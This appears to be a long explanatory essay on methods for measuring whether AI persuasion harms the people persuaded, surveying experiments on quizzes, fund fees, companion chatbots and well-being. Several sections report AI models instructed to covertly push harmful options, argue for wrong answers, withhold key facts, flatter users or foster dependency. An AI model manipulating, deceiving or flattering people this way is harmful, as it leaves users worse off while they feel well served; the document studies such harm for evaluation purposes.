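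An experiment on coffee mugs illustrates the problem. Students who chose between a mug and various sums of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Other students, who received the mug first and then said what they would sell it for, valued it at $7.12. It is hard to think of a good reason for the difference, so something seems irrational. But we still can't tell whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

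Even a much more intelligent person might still be influenced by how options are presented. Infante and colleagues imagine a man called SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intellect, Gandhi's self-control and every published fact in his memory, but is otherwise ordinary. Ordinary customers in a cafeteria tend to take whatever is displayed most prominently. The position of the cream cake might affect SuperReasoner too, because knowing everything about cream cake may not tell him whether he feels like having some today.

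Shemmer raises a similar difficulty for Railton. Suppose your fully informed self converts to a religion, and the evidence permits the conversion but doesn't require it. He now wants you to convert too, though doing so would be unreasonable from your current perspective. A debriefed participant could be in a similar position after a long talk with a persuasive AI, if the facts allow her old and new views equally.

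Sugden raised this kind of objection to the phrase "as judged by themselves" in a 2016 article, and Sunstein wrote his paper in reply. Sunstein concedes that some cases are hard. In one, Mary is automatically enrolled in a cheap health plan with limited coverage and prefers it, while in a parallel world she is enrolled in an expensive plan with better coverage and prefers that. She judges herself better off either way, so we can't use her judgement to decide which plan to give her. Sunstein thinks we then have to investigate her welfare directly or look at what informed people pick when they choose actively.

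He denies that this makes the criterion useless. He thinks many people have clear goals or acknowledged self-control problems, and that their judgements settle the matter. Even in hard cases, the criterion rules some things out. If a cafeteria puts the salads in front and a customer eats one and dislikes it, the nudge has failed by her own judgement. But he admits he is somewhat uneasy about counting a nudge as a success because it changed what people want, and quotes the end of *1984*, where Winston Smith has come to love Big Brother.

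Sugden answers with another of Sunstein's characters, Thomas, who agrees to an operation because his doctor stresses what he could lose without it. Sunstein had assumed that Thomas would be content with whichever option the doctor recommended. Sugden imagines that, shortly before the operation, Thomas reads a website that stresses the risks of surgery and wishes he had refused. He argues that if Thomas's judgement depends on how someone presents the options, it will still do so after the nudge, so it can't determine which presentation Thomas should have had.

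Sunstein's defence is convincing for pill reminders but less convincing for persuasion experiments, where researchers often pick topics on which people are open to argument. But Infante and colleagues don't claim that every preference is this unstable. They accept that a household makes a mistake when it pays more than it needs to for exactly the same energy. The man who bought monitoring that his bank gave him for free made a similar mistake, and researchers can predict that he would want his money back without relying on a theory of an inner agent.

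### Telling endorsement from its imitations

Researchers can check whether participants have a settled view by asking in more than one way. In the debriefing, half of them could hear about the risky fund's possible gains first, and half about its possible losses first. If the two halves give very different verdicts, or if the same people change their answers from one week to the next, the participants probably don't have much of a settled view.

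Persuasion that survives reflection is harder to detect because it looks like success. Participants have the facts and are still pleased after two weeks to think. The best check is to assign the direction of persuasion at random. If people whom the AI steered toward the risky fund steadily endorse it, and similar people whom it steered toward the stable fund steadily endorse that one, they are all in Mary's position. Their answers don't show whether the AI harmed them.

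Participants may also say what they think the researchers want to hear, and after a debriefing about manipulation they may well guess that this is regret. Sugden makes a related complaint about a survey by Sunstein in which 70% of about 200 people said they had a self-control issue. The question began by saying that many people believe they have one, which Sugden calls "a classic nudge in itself". He would rather count how many people use tools that restrain them, such as the "panic button" that lets online gamblers lock themselves out of their accounts. In a persuasion experiment, a sign of this problem would be that many participants say they regret their choice but few reverse it when doing so costs a little money.

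Resentment has the opposite effect on re-choice, because an angry participant may give up something she wants. To estimate how much this matters, researchers can debrief people whom the AI didn't need to persuade. Suppose they recruit only people who already prefer the stable fund, and randomly assign each to an AI that is neutral, promotes the stable fund, or promotes the risky fund. Everyone then learns the truth about the AI they talked with, sees the same figures for both funds, and chooses again. The results below are invented.

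| What the AI did | Chose the stable fund before debriefing | Chose it after debriefing |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed neutral | 80% | 78% |
| Promoted the stable fund | 90% | 68% |
| Promoted the risky fund | 40% | 70% |

If the debriefing had only undone the AI's influence, the second group would have returned to about 78%, like the neutral group. It fell to 68%, which suggests that resentment of the AI's pushing led around 10 people in 100 to abandon a fund they had wanted from the start. If resentment was equally strong in the third group, it explains 10 of the 30 points by which that group moved back to the stable fund. Without it, only 60% of the third group would have chosen the stable fund, 18 points fewer than in the neutral group. A researcher who had not included the second group would see only that the third group ended 8 points below the neutral group, and might conclude that the debriefing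 had reversed nearly all of the persuasion.

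## Judging by an answer known to be better for the target

If researchers know in advance which choice is better for the target, they can count how many people the AI moved away from it, whatever those people say afterwards. For example, a quiz question has the same correct answer even if a participant resents being manipulated, whereas that resentment may lead her to give up a fund she wanted.

Researchers can know which answer is better for the target in four ways, each relying on a larger assumption than the one before. They can pay participants for making one choice rather than another, offer something that leaves its buyer worse off whatever happens, look at what well-informed people choose, or label an option harmful on their own judgement.

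### Paying people for the better choice

Experimental economists faced a similar problem when testing whether markets deliver goods to the people who value them most, because they couldn't directly observe what the goods were worth to each buyer. Vernon Smith's solution, described in *Experimental Economics: Induced Value Theory* (1976), was to set the values himself. If an experimenter promises to redeem an otherwise worthless token for $5, the token has an *induced value* of $5. A participant who buys it for $3 gains $2, and one whom an AI persuades to pay $6 loses $1.

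The method assumes that people always want more money. Smith later added other conditions, including that the payment must depend on what participants choose and must outweigh anything else they care about in the task, such as finishing early. Persuasion experiments could easily fail to meet the last condition, because a participant might knowingly give a wrong answer to please a friendly chatbot and not mind losing a few pence.

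If the conditions hold, though, researchers don't need a general theory of what is good for people. They also avoid the problem of changing tastes, because an AI can't change what the experimenter will pay for the token. With a thriller, an AI can make the book worth $9 to a reader who would have paid $5.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025; since revised) applied this idea to a quiz. In the main experiment, 888 people answered ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. About a fifth worked alone. The others discussed each question with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or with a participant who earned money by persuading them. For each question, software randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. In one conversation, Claude insisted that Darwin had sailed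 on the Endeavour rather than the Beagle. Quiz takers knew only that the advice "may or may not be helpful".

The researchers later ran a similar experiment with the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 and a partly different set of questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in both experiments. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Persuader | Working alone | Persuader argued for the right answer | Persuader argued for the wrong answer | Average of the two directions | Difference from working alone |
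|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% | 68.75% | −1.45 points |
| Paid human | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% | 70.2% | 0 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% | 70.7% | −4.6 points |

When Claude argued for wrong answers, people answered about 15 fewer questions correctly per 100. This estimate needs a control group because Claude didn't cause all of the errors. Quiz takers went along with its wrong answers 46% of the time, but people working alone got about 30% of the questions wrong.

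Averaging the two directions hides nearly all of this. A researcher who compared everyone who talked with Claude to everyone who worked alone would find a difference of about 1.5 points and might conclude that Claude was harmless. For the human persuaders, the gains and losses cancelled out exactly. Researchers often have good reasons to assign the direction of persuasion at random, since this balances out any tendency to favour one answer. But to measure harm, they must report the results for each direction separately and know which direction was bad for the target, which nobody knew in Google DeepMind's fund experiment.

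Quiz takers' confidence was a poor indicator of the losses. People who talked with Claude were slightly less accurate overall than people who worked alone, but their average confidence was higher (78.9% versus 66.5%).

The method requires a known right answer, but about a third of the questions asked for forecasts, such as whether the US stock market would rise by a certain date, so no one knew the right answer during the conversation. When Liu and colleagues left these questions out, Claude's effects grew to a gain of about 14 points and a loss of about 19.

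### Starting with people who are already right

Another way to stop gains from hiding losses is to start with people who have the right answer and count how many the AI talks out of it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) did this in the third of the four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* They gave 420 undergraduates 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then assigned each student an AI adviser for five of them. The last of the five was the question the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. The AI always argued for the wrong answer to that question, so every student it persuaded went from a right answer to a wrong one.

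Some students had an AI adviser that had also been wrong about the four earlier questions. It talked 21% of them out of their answer to the last question if they had seen the correct answer after each conversation, and 48% if they hadn't. Students who got no feedback relied on the AI about as much when it had been right all four times. It changed the answers of 38% of them, which isn't significantly different from 48%.

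The conversation itself mattered too. Other students saw only a one-line hint naming the wrong answer, and 16% of those who had received four wrong hints and no feedback changed their answer.

An evaluator who marks each answer as participants go along may therefore underestimate how much the AI would harm people who never find out that it misled them. The man with the identity-theft subscription, for instance, took a year to find out. Jones and colleagues mention no bonus for correct answers when describing their procedure, so their test has known answers rather than induced values. The students lost an accurate belief but apparently no money.

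### Misleading people without lying

Quizzes are best suited to detecting the effects of false claims, but an AI can also mislead people by telling them only part of the truth. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) designed a game that the persuader wins by doing this. The persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of AI models, the speed of development and public trust. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target knows only five.

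In the second of the three experiments, human targets played a character with assigned values, so the researchers could calculate how good each proposal was for the character. They designed every game so that the target would at first prefer one proposal, say C, would switch to A, the one the persuader wanted, if she learned two particular facts, and would prefer B if she learned everything. OpenAI's o3 model was more successful with human targets than human persuaders were, and the difference was significant when the persuader could see what the target knew and valued.

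A target who chooses A does worse than she would have with all the facts, but not necessarily worse than if nobody had talked to her, because the rules don't fix how A compares with C. Suppose A is really worth 1 point to her, B is worth 3 and C is worth 2. The persuader has left her a point worse off by moving her from C to A. If C is worth nothing, the same persuader has left her a point better off but kept her from gaining 3. Researchers would have to report both comparisons to distinguish an adviser who withholds the best option from one who talks people out of a better option.

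If researchers paid targets for their points, the game of selective truth would have real stakes. In the third experiment, Moore and colleagues instead let targets judge the proposals by their own values. This is more like ordinary persuasion, but the researchers can no longer score targets' choices against a known payoff.

### Dominated options

Paying people based on the results of their choices shows which choice is better for them only if they know what they will get or are equally willing to take risks. Researchers could pay our investor whatever her fund earned and still not know whether putting $450 or $800 in the risky fund was better for her, because that depends partly on how much risk she is willing to take. They can avoid this problem by using a *dominated option*, which is worse than an available alternative in at least one respect and better in none.

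Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, a working paper from the University of Bayreuth, created one out of fund fees. Participants first decided how much of 100 units of experimental money to invest in each of six periods. They then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same invented index. Provider A charged 2 units for each purchase and 9% of the fund's final value. Provider B charged 6 units and 3%. In simplified form:

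final payout = (amount invested − purchase fee) × (1 − final fee) × growth factor

The growth factor depends on how the index moves, but it is the same for both providers, so the one with the larger product of the first two terms pays more in every possible market. For someone investing 50 units, that product is 48 × 0.91 = 43.68 with A and 44 × 0.97 = 42.68 with B, so A is better. For someone investing 100 units, it is 89.18 with A and 91.18 with B, so B is better. The better provider switches from A to B between 66 and 67 units. Participants fixed the amount they would invest before they saw the exact fees or got any advice, so the researchers knew which provider was better for each person, however cautious that person was.

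A chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini then promoted one provider, chosen at random. Some participants learned that the chatbot came from their bank, and that another participant representing the bank could earn a bonus depending on their choice. Others talked with a human who earned a commission for persuading them.

| Adviser | Chose the better provider when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better provider when the adviser promoted the worse one |
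|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Ordinary participant | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Self-reported financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Without any advice, 63.7% chose the better provider. The chatbot therefore caused about 29 people in 100 to choose a fund that would pay them less in every market, and mentioning the bank's interest made no significant difference. (The results for financial advisers come from a smaller, exploratory group.)

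These results also show that a control group's choices can be a poor guide to people's interests. Among participants who invested 66 units or less, only 28.1% of those without advice chose the better provider. Greubel and colleagues suggest that people may simply look for the lower management fee, as they might when comparing real funds. A researcher who trusted this group's choices would have concluded that the worse provider was right for these participants, and that a chatbot promoting the better one harmed them.

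Participants who invested more than that did much better on their own, with 87.7% choosing the better provider. That share fell to 48.4% when the chatbot promoted the worse one.

Researchers also could not have relied on complaints, because participants were still fairly satisfied on average when the chatbot promoted the worse provider. They rated its advice 3.75 out of 5 in that case, compared with 4.08 when it promoted the better provider, a statistically significant difference.

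Dominance shows which choice is worse but not how much worse. The fees and the odds of the index rising imply that an investor who put in 100 units would lose about 5.6p on average by choosing the wrong provider, and that no investor's expected loss would reach 10p. By comparison, participants earned £4.46 on average, including a fixed £2.50 for taking part.

Outside the laboratory, researchers also have to assume that the options are the same in every other way. Two real funds may track the same index, but one may have a better app or better customer service. Greubel and colleagues propose that firms shouldn't recommend a dominated product unless they can document something about the client that reverses the ranking. The identity-theft subscription is nearly dominated, because the man already had the same service for free. Most choices that worry people are much less clear. For example,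 neither of the sleep tablets in Google DeepMind's study dominates the other.

### What informed people choose

When no option is dominated, researchers can look at what experts choose for themselves. Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues did this in *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?* (2015), using American households' shopping records. Brand-name headache remedies usually cost more than store-brand versions with the same active ingredient. The average shopper chose the national brand 26% of the time, while pharmacists chose it 9% of the time. Pharmacists buy these remedies for the same purpose as other shoppers, so the gap suggests that many other shoppers pay extra because they don't know the products are equivalent.

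An evaluator could use the pharmacists' rate as a benchmark. If an AI raised other shoppers' brand purchases from 26% to 50%, it would be moving them away from what people seem to choose when they understand the product. This would be evidence of harm to the group, but it wouldn't show which shoppers were harmed, because some pharmacists also buy the brand and a particular shopper might share their reasons.

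The benchmark assumes that experts differ from other people in what they know, not in what they want. This assumption is fairly plausible for aspirin but less so for food. Bronnenberg and colleagues also found that chefs buy fewer national brands of pantry staples such as salt and sugar. But for most food and drink, the researchers attributed much less of the extra price of brands to misinformation than they did for health products. A chef who buys cheap sugar may know that it is identical to the branded kind, but his choice of coffee may reflect personal taste.

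Experts can also be wrong. Greubel and colleagues cite research showing that financial advisers may invest their own money in the same costly products they recommend to clients. If evaluators treated those advisers' portfolios as the informed choice, an AI that sold expensive funds would look harmless.

Elections have no payoff that researchers could set or calculate, and experts on politics vote for different parties. The political scientists Richard Lau and David Redlawsk proposed another benchmark in *Voting Correctly* (1997). They count a vote as correct if the voter would have cast the same vote with full information. They tested this by having people vote in a mock election, then giving them much more information about the candidates and asking whether they would change their vote. They also estimated correct votes from surveys by comparing each voter's positions and priorities with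 what the candidates stood for. By this estimate, about 75% of voters in the American presidential elections from 1972 to 1988 voted correctly.

In an AI experiment, researchers could record each participant's positions, work out which candidate fits them best, and then see whether the AI moves her away from that candidate. They would have to record the positions before the AI tries to persuade her, because if it changes her mind about immigration as well as about the candidates, her new vote might match her new opinions.

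The survey method also requires researchers to decide how much each issue should count, and different weights may favour different candidates. Even a clearly incorrect vote may not harm the voter herself. One vote almost never decides an election, and she may have voted for what she thought was best for others. Correct voting is therefore a good test of whether an AI led someone to act against her political values, but it is only loosely related to her self-interest.

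### Options that researchers label harmful

Researchers can study many more kinds of decision if they write the options themselves and decide which ones are harmful. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this with 233 people in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*. Each person read three short requests from an invented user and rated four possible responses before and after talking with an AI. The researchers had labelled one response optimal and the other three harmful.

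Half of the participants considered purchases: a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medicine and a place to buy clothes online. One harmful option was a product that didn't exist, one had unnecessary features and cost more than the user's budget, and one looked cheap but came with ongoing fees. The other half considered emotional problems, such as a quarrel with a close friend. The optimal response was to deal with the problem actively, and the harmful ones were to avoid it, vent about it or blame oneself.

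The researchers instructed OpenAI's GPT-4o either to help the user or to covertly promote one of the harmful options, and in one version they also gave it a list of manipulative strategies. The table shows how often participants made what the researchers call a negative shift.

| | Helpful AI | AI with a hidden goal | AI with a hidden goal and strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
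| Emotional problems | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

The paper's abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two purchase figures. The results section and the detailed statistical table both give the figures shown here, which imply a larger effect.

Sabour and colleagues counted a shift as negative if a participant moved from the optimal option to a harmful one or from one harmful option to another, so the 61% in the table is not the share of people the AI harmed. For example, a participant who switched from the over-budget tracker to the one with continuing fees would count, even though she may have ended up no worse off by the researchers' own standard. The average ratings are easier to interpret. After participants talked about purchases with the AI that had a hidden goal, their ratings of the optimal option fell from 6.4 to 5.8 out of 10, and ratings of the option it was promoting rose from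 5.5 to 7.0. With the helpful AI, ratings of the optimal option rose from 6.2 to 7.2.

More importantly, participants had nothing at stake. Their choices were hypothetical, which helped protect them, and their pay didn't depend on which option they preferred. They were also choosing for an invented user, so the researchers judged that user's interests rather than those of the people the AI was persuading. The experiment is evidence that an AI can change people's opinions about what someone should do, but it doesn't show that anyone would have bought the tracker.

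Some of the labels are more convincing than others. The invented user had stated a maximum budget, so a product that costs more conflicts with what he said he wanted. The emotional labels rely on research linking avoidance, venting and self-blame to depression and anxiety. But a response that is bad for people on average can still be right for a particular person. For example, waiting a week before talking to an angry friend might be wise.

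Even when the AI was meant to help, 28% of purchase decisions were negative shifts. Sabour and colleagues suggest that biases in the model may be responsible. Participants may also have disagreed with the labels, since before any conversation they rated the optimal purchase only slightly above the one the researchers had chosen for the AI to promote. An evaluator could check this by asking independent judges to pick the best option based only on the user's request. If a third of them picked an option labeled "harmful", it would be hard to attribute participants' similar choices to the AI's persuasion.

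### Who decides what is better?

All of these methods let someone other than the target decide what is good for her, which many people consider paternalistic. Some also object that researchers tend to measure money because it is easy to count, and end up treating it as the only good. Someone may buy a branded painkiller because she trusts it and doesn't want to think about the choice, or pay more for a book to support a local shop. If researchers count only money, both choices look like mistakes.

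Recording that an investor picked the dominated fund doesn't stop her from picking it, so measuring isn't the same as interfering. But many evaluations are meant to inform rules about what an AI may say or sell, and if the researchers are wrong about what people want, those rules may be wrong too.

A better reply is to limit the standard to goals that participants accept before the conversation. Researchers could ask each participant whether she wants the fund that will pay her the most and whether anything else matters to her choice. They would then count a loss only for participants who said that the payout was all that mattered. The researchers would still decide which fund pays more, but they could do that by arithmetic. A version of the tracker experiment could similarly use participants' own money and budgets instead of the invented user's.

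This makes the standard partly a form of endorsement, and people can have good reasons to change what they want, as Sunstein's Jonathan did when warnings put him off phoning friends while driving. Researchers can avoid such cases by choosing tasks where people are unlikely to find a good reason to change their goal. For example, someone answering a question about Darwin's ship is very unlikely to learn anything that would make her want to get it wrong and lose the money.

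Because of that caution, researchers can't study persuasion that works by changing people's goals. For example, someone who joins a cult may have wanted a career and a family beforehand, and may sincerely want neither a year later.

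## Judging by the target's well-being over time

Someone who gave up a career and a family for a cult may never want them back, but researchers can still find out whether she is lonelier or more depressed than she would have been otherwise. They can do the same when an AI advises a man to leave his job, or gradually becomes something he talks to every evening. In these cases, researchers can't set the right answer in advance as they can with a quiz. There may not even be a choice to score, because a man can drift away from his friends without ever deciding to.

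Well-being over time is a form of objective welfare, even though it is self-reported, because researchers ask targets how they have been feeling, not whether they approve of the AI.

### What the scales ask

Most well-being questionnaires are short. In the PHQ-2, a screening test for depression, people report how often in the past two weeks they have had little interest or pleasure in doing things, and how often they have felt down or hopeless. Each answer scores from 0 to 3, and a total of 3 or more suggests that they may be depressed. The GAD-2 screens for anxiety in the same way. The WHO-5 covers good feelings, such as cheerfulness and calm, and the UCLA scale covers signs of loneliness, such as feeling left out. In life satisfaction questions, people rate their life as a whole, which can differ from mood, as when a new father is exhausted and irritable but very satisfied with his life.

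Because these scales use different units, researchers often report effects in standard deviations (SD), which measure how much scores vary from person to person. A gain of 0.1 SD would move someone from the middle of a group to a score higher than about 54% of the group's.

### Why a follow-up needs random assignment

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who remained more socially engaged with chatbots had lower well-being, and spending less time with other people statistically accounted for most of this link. The chatbots may have replaced time with people, but users may also have turned to chatbots because they had little human company.

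An experiment can run into the same problem if participants decide how much to use the AI. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 981 people talked with ChatGPT for at least a few minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and the kind of topic, but not how long people talked. Participants who talked for longer ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, but here again the longer use could be a cause or an effect. Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, but the study had no comparison group that didn't use a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues note that they can't rule out holidays or the change of season as the reason.

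A randomised follow-up avoids both difficulties. Researchers measure everyone's well-being, randomly choose who talks with the AI, measure everyone again weeks later, and compare the average change in the two groups.

Suppose loneliness falls by 5 points in the AI group and by 8 points in the comparison group. Most people who used the AI feel less lonely than before, but the AI has left them 3 points lonelier than they would have been without it.

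The result still depends on what the comparison group does. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of research on companion chatbots, describes a six-week study in which students with a wellness companion ended up with better well-being than students without one. In another study in the review, daily texting with a chatbot reduced loneliness less than daily texting with a randomly chosen person. A companion chatbot could therefore be good for someone who would otherwise sit alone but bad for someone who would otherwise text a friend.

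### Advice that people follow

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment with 2,302 UK adults. Most of them spent 20 minutes talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o about a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen comparison group talked to it about hobbies. Everyone answered questionnaires about depression, anxiety, sleep, physical symptoms, mood and life in general before the conversation, straight after it, and two to three weeks later. The researchers combined the answers into one well-being score.

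At the follow-up, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the AI's advice. GPT-4o also gave the hobby group advice about their hobbies, and 59.5% of them said they had followed it. Straight after the conversation, the people who had discussed a problem had slightly lower well-being than the hobby group, partly because chatting about hobbies had cheered people up. By the follow-up, the difference had disappeared and well-being in both groups had returned roughly to its starting level.

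An evaluator who used influence as a proxy for harm would have flagged this chatbot, because people acted on its advice, even on serious matters. There was no sign in their well-being scores that this left them better or worse off. When the AI had personal information about participants, they followed its advice slightly more often (77.7% versus 73.6%), and their well-being at the follow-up was also slightly higher.

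The trial also shows why researchers need a comparison group to count how many people AI advice harmed. Around 6–8% of participants got noticeably worse on the depression or anxiety test between the first session and the follow-up, but the rate was about the same in the comparison group, who had talked about gardening or football.

These results provide little evidence about an AI designed to get something from its user. GPT-4o had no hidden goal, and Luettgau and colleagues used a second model to catch and replace potentially harmful messages before participants saw them. Because every participant talked with an AI, the trial also can't show whether either kind of conversation was better than none.

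### Liking an AI and wanting it

Companion chatbots raise a different worry, that people will keep using them without benefiting. Addiction researchers distinguish *liking* an experience (enjoying it) from *wanting* it (feeling driven to seek it out). The two usually go together, but a smoker may crave cigarettes he barely enjoys.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a friendly AI could make the two diverge. They adjusted the internal workings of Meta's Llama 3.1 to produce five versions, whose behavior ranged from cold and formal to very warm and relationship-seeking. In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either personal matters or government policy.

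In the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, this advantage had shrunk to 4 points. The warm versions also improved people's mood more during conversations, but this benefit shrank too. Participants increasingly agreed that they felt sad when the week's conversations were over, and this sadness grew faster with the warm versions. Those who had talked with a warm version were also more interested in seeking AI companionship in the future. Afterwards, the warm and cold groups didn't differ in emotional health (a difference of 0.00 SD, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.05), and they didn't differ significantly in social health.

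Wanting rose while liking fell, but both changes were modest. On average, participants still liked the warm versions more than the cold ones. Much of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the AI, and it is normal to feel a little sad when something pleasant ends. In a test of behaviour, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, but the warm versions as a group didn't get significantly more goodbyes than the cold ones.

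Kirk and colleagues also found that 23% of individual participants showed signs of dependency, which they defined as wanting the AI more over time while liking it less. But about a quarter would have shown that combination if their ratings of liking and wanting had drifted up or down at random, so the comparison between groups is better evidence. It implies about one extra case for every 23 people who talked with a warm version instead of a cold one. A "case" here is a pattern in someone's ratings and needn't involve any loss of health, friends or money.

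Flattery produced a similar gap between how conversations felt and how they affected people. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 1,364 Americans spent three weeks in one of four groups. Three groups had 12 conversations with an AI that flattered them, stayed neutral or challenged them, and the fourth had no AI. The researchers chose topics where flattery might do damage, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

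People felt better and more understood after talking with the flattering AI than with the other AIs. But they rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They spent about as much time with other people, and their general mood was no different. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that friends and relatives seemed less understanding compared with an AI that always agreed. The difference in satisfaction is small and comes from an exploratory measure, so the result needs to be replicated.

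In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the flattering one. A developer who relied on people's choices, or on how they felt after each conversation, would pick the flattering AI. Return visits could also mislead, since people may come back more from wanting to use the AI than from liking it. In the study of real conversations with Claude, users rated many exchanges favorably even though those exchanges risked distorting their beliefs. To know whether an AI is good for people, researchers have to measure how people's lives are going outside the conversation, preferably some weeks later.

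### Taking the AI away

Many people already use AI every day, so researchers can no longer study how they respond to starting, but they can study how they respond to stopping. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and used a browser extension to block the main services. The one-day group served as the comparison, so everyone knew they were in a study about quitting, which should reduce the temptation to report what the researchers seemed to expect.

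The people who stopped using ChatGPT for two weeks became less lonely than the comparison group, by 0.10 SD during the break and by 0.16 SD two weeks after it ended. They also saw more people in person. Most had used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and some said that without it they had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas. Their mood and broader well-being didn't change significantly. The loneliness result is somewhat uncertain because 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group. A reanalysis that adjusted for this gave similar results, though.

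These people used ChatGPT daily by choice, so by revealed preference it seems good for them. We could measure how good by the payment each person would require to stop, but Zhao and colleagues recruited only people who would stop for $40 a week. Participants therefore thought AI was worth at most $40 a week to them, and the sample excludes anyone who would have demanded more, possibly including the most dependent users.

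An earlier experiment measured both the price people put on Facebook and their well-being. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, had people deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Those who deactivated spent more time with family and friends, knew less about the news and reported higher well-being. Afterwards, they valued Facebook less than people who had kept it, and they continued to use it less.

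Suppose a user demands $80 to give up Facebook for four weeks, feels happier without it, and then demands $70 to give it up for another four. Facebook is still worth $70 to her for those four weeks, even though her mood suggests that it harms her. Allcott and colleagues conclude that the usual way of estimating a product's benefits, from what people would pay for it or accept to give it up, may overstate them. The fall in price suggests that some users had misjudged life without Facebook, though a month away may also have changed their tastes. Someone could also sensibly pay to keep a service that makes her slightly less happy if she relies on it for news or to hear about events like her cousin's wedding.

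### What well-being scores can miss

Most of the effects in these studies are small, and small effects are expensive to detect. For a simple comparison of two equal groups, a common rule of thumb is:

people needed per group ≈ 16 ÷ (effect in SD)²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual threshold for statistical significance.

| True effect | People needed per group |
|---|---|
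| 0.30 SD | about 180 |
| 0.10 SD | 1,600 |
| 0.06 SD | about 4,400 |
| 0.02 SD | 40,000 |

Researchers need fewer participants if they measure each one several times, as Zhao and colleagues did. But Zhao and colleagues planned their study to detect an effect of 0.3 SD and found one of 0.1 SD. When a study is too small to reliably detect an effect, the estimates that reach significance are mostly overestimates, so the true effect may be even smaller.

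Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, enough to measure very small effects and about 20 times as many in total as the largest previous study. Staying off Facebook for six weeks instead of one improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 SD, and staying off Instagram improved it by 0.041 SD. The Instagram effect was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the many outcomes they had tested. The Facebook effect seemed to come mainly from people over 35, and the Instagram effect from women under 25. These patterns emerged from exploratory analysis, but they would have been very hard to detect in smaller experiments.

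Severe harm to a few people can also be hard to detect in an average. If an AI lowers the well-being of one user in 100 by 2 SD and doesn't affect anyone else, the average falls by only 0.02 SD, which would take 80,000 participants to detect. Counting the people who get much worse requires fewer participants, but detecting a rise from 7% to 8% in the share who deteriorate would still take about 11,000 per group, compared with around 250 in the advice trial's hobby group.

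Harm can also become harder to detect over time, because people get used to losses. A man whom an AI persuades to cut off his brother may be miserable for a month and back to his usual well-being score within a year, even though the two are still estranged. Measuring well-being several times is better than measuring it once, since researchers who follow up only late will miss the misery, and those who follow up only early will miss any harm that builds slowly. But even repeated measurements won't record the estrangement unless researchers ask about it.

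Some losses never affect how people feel. The Facebook users who quit knew less about the news, which a mood scale would not measure. Someone who believes a flattering falsehood may be happier for it. The man who paid $120 for identity-theft monitoring he already had would probably have reported the same sleep, mood and life satisfaction if he had kept the money.

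## Staging a loss without harming the participant

To observe outcome harm, researchers need permission from a review board, the committee that approves research on people, for a study that works only if an AI gets people to choose badly. Boards approve such studies, largely because they and the researchers compare the participant with different baselines.

Suppose a study promises £3 plus a bonus of up to £2, and an AI talks a participant out of £1 of the bonus, so she goes home with £4. The researchers compare her with the control group, whose members took home £5, and record a loss of £1. The ethics board compares her with someone who never signed up, and finds that she gave up some time and gained £4. Most safeguards similarly leave participants worse off than the control group, so that researchers can measure a loss, but no worse off than if they had never taken part.

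### What a review board asks

American research ethics is based on three principles from the Belmont Report, which a national commission published in 1979. *Respect for persons* means letting people make an informed decision about whether to take part, and protecting those who are less able to decide. *Beneficence* means keeping possible harms as small as the research allows and making sure the likely benefits justify them. *Justice* means sharing the burdens of research fairly, so that researchers don't pick people because they are poor or easy to manipulate.

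Respect for persons causes the most obvious difficulty. Someone who knows that a chatbot will try to talk her out of £1 will be on her guard, and researchers will learn little about how she would react to the same chatbot at home. The Belmont Report lets researchers withhold information if the study couldn't work otherwise, any undisclosed risks are minimal, and there is an adequate plan to debrief participants where appropriate. Under these conditions they can hide the AI's goal, but they must still tell participants about any risk of a serious loss.

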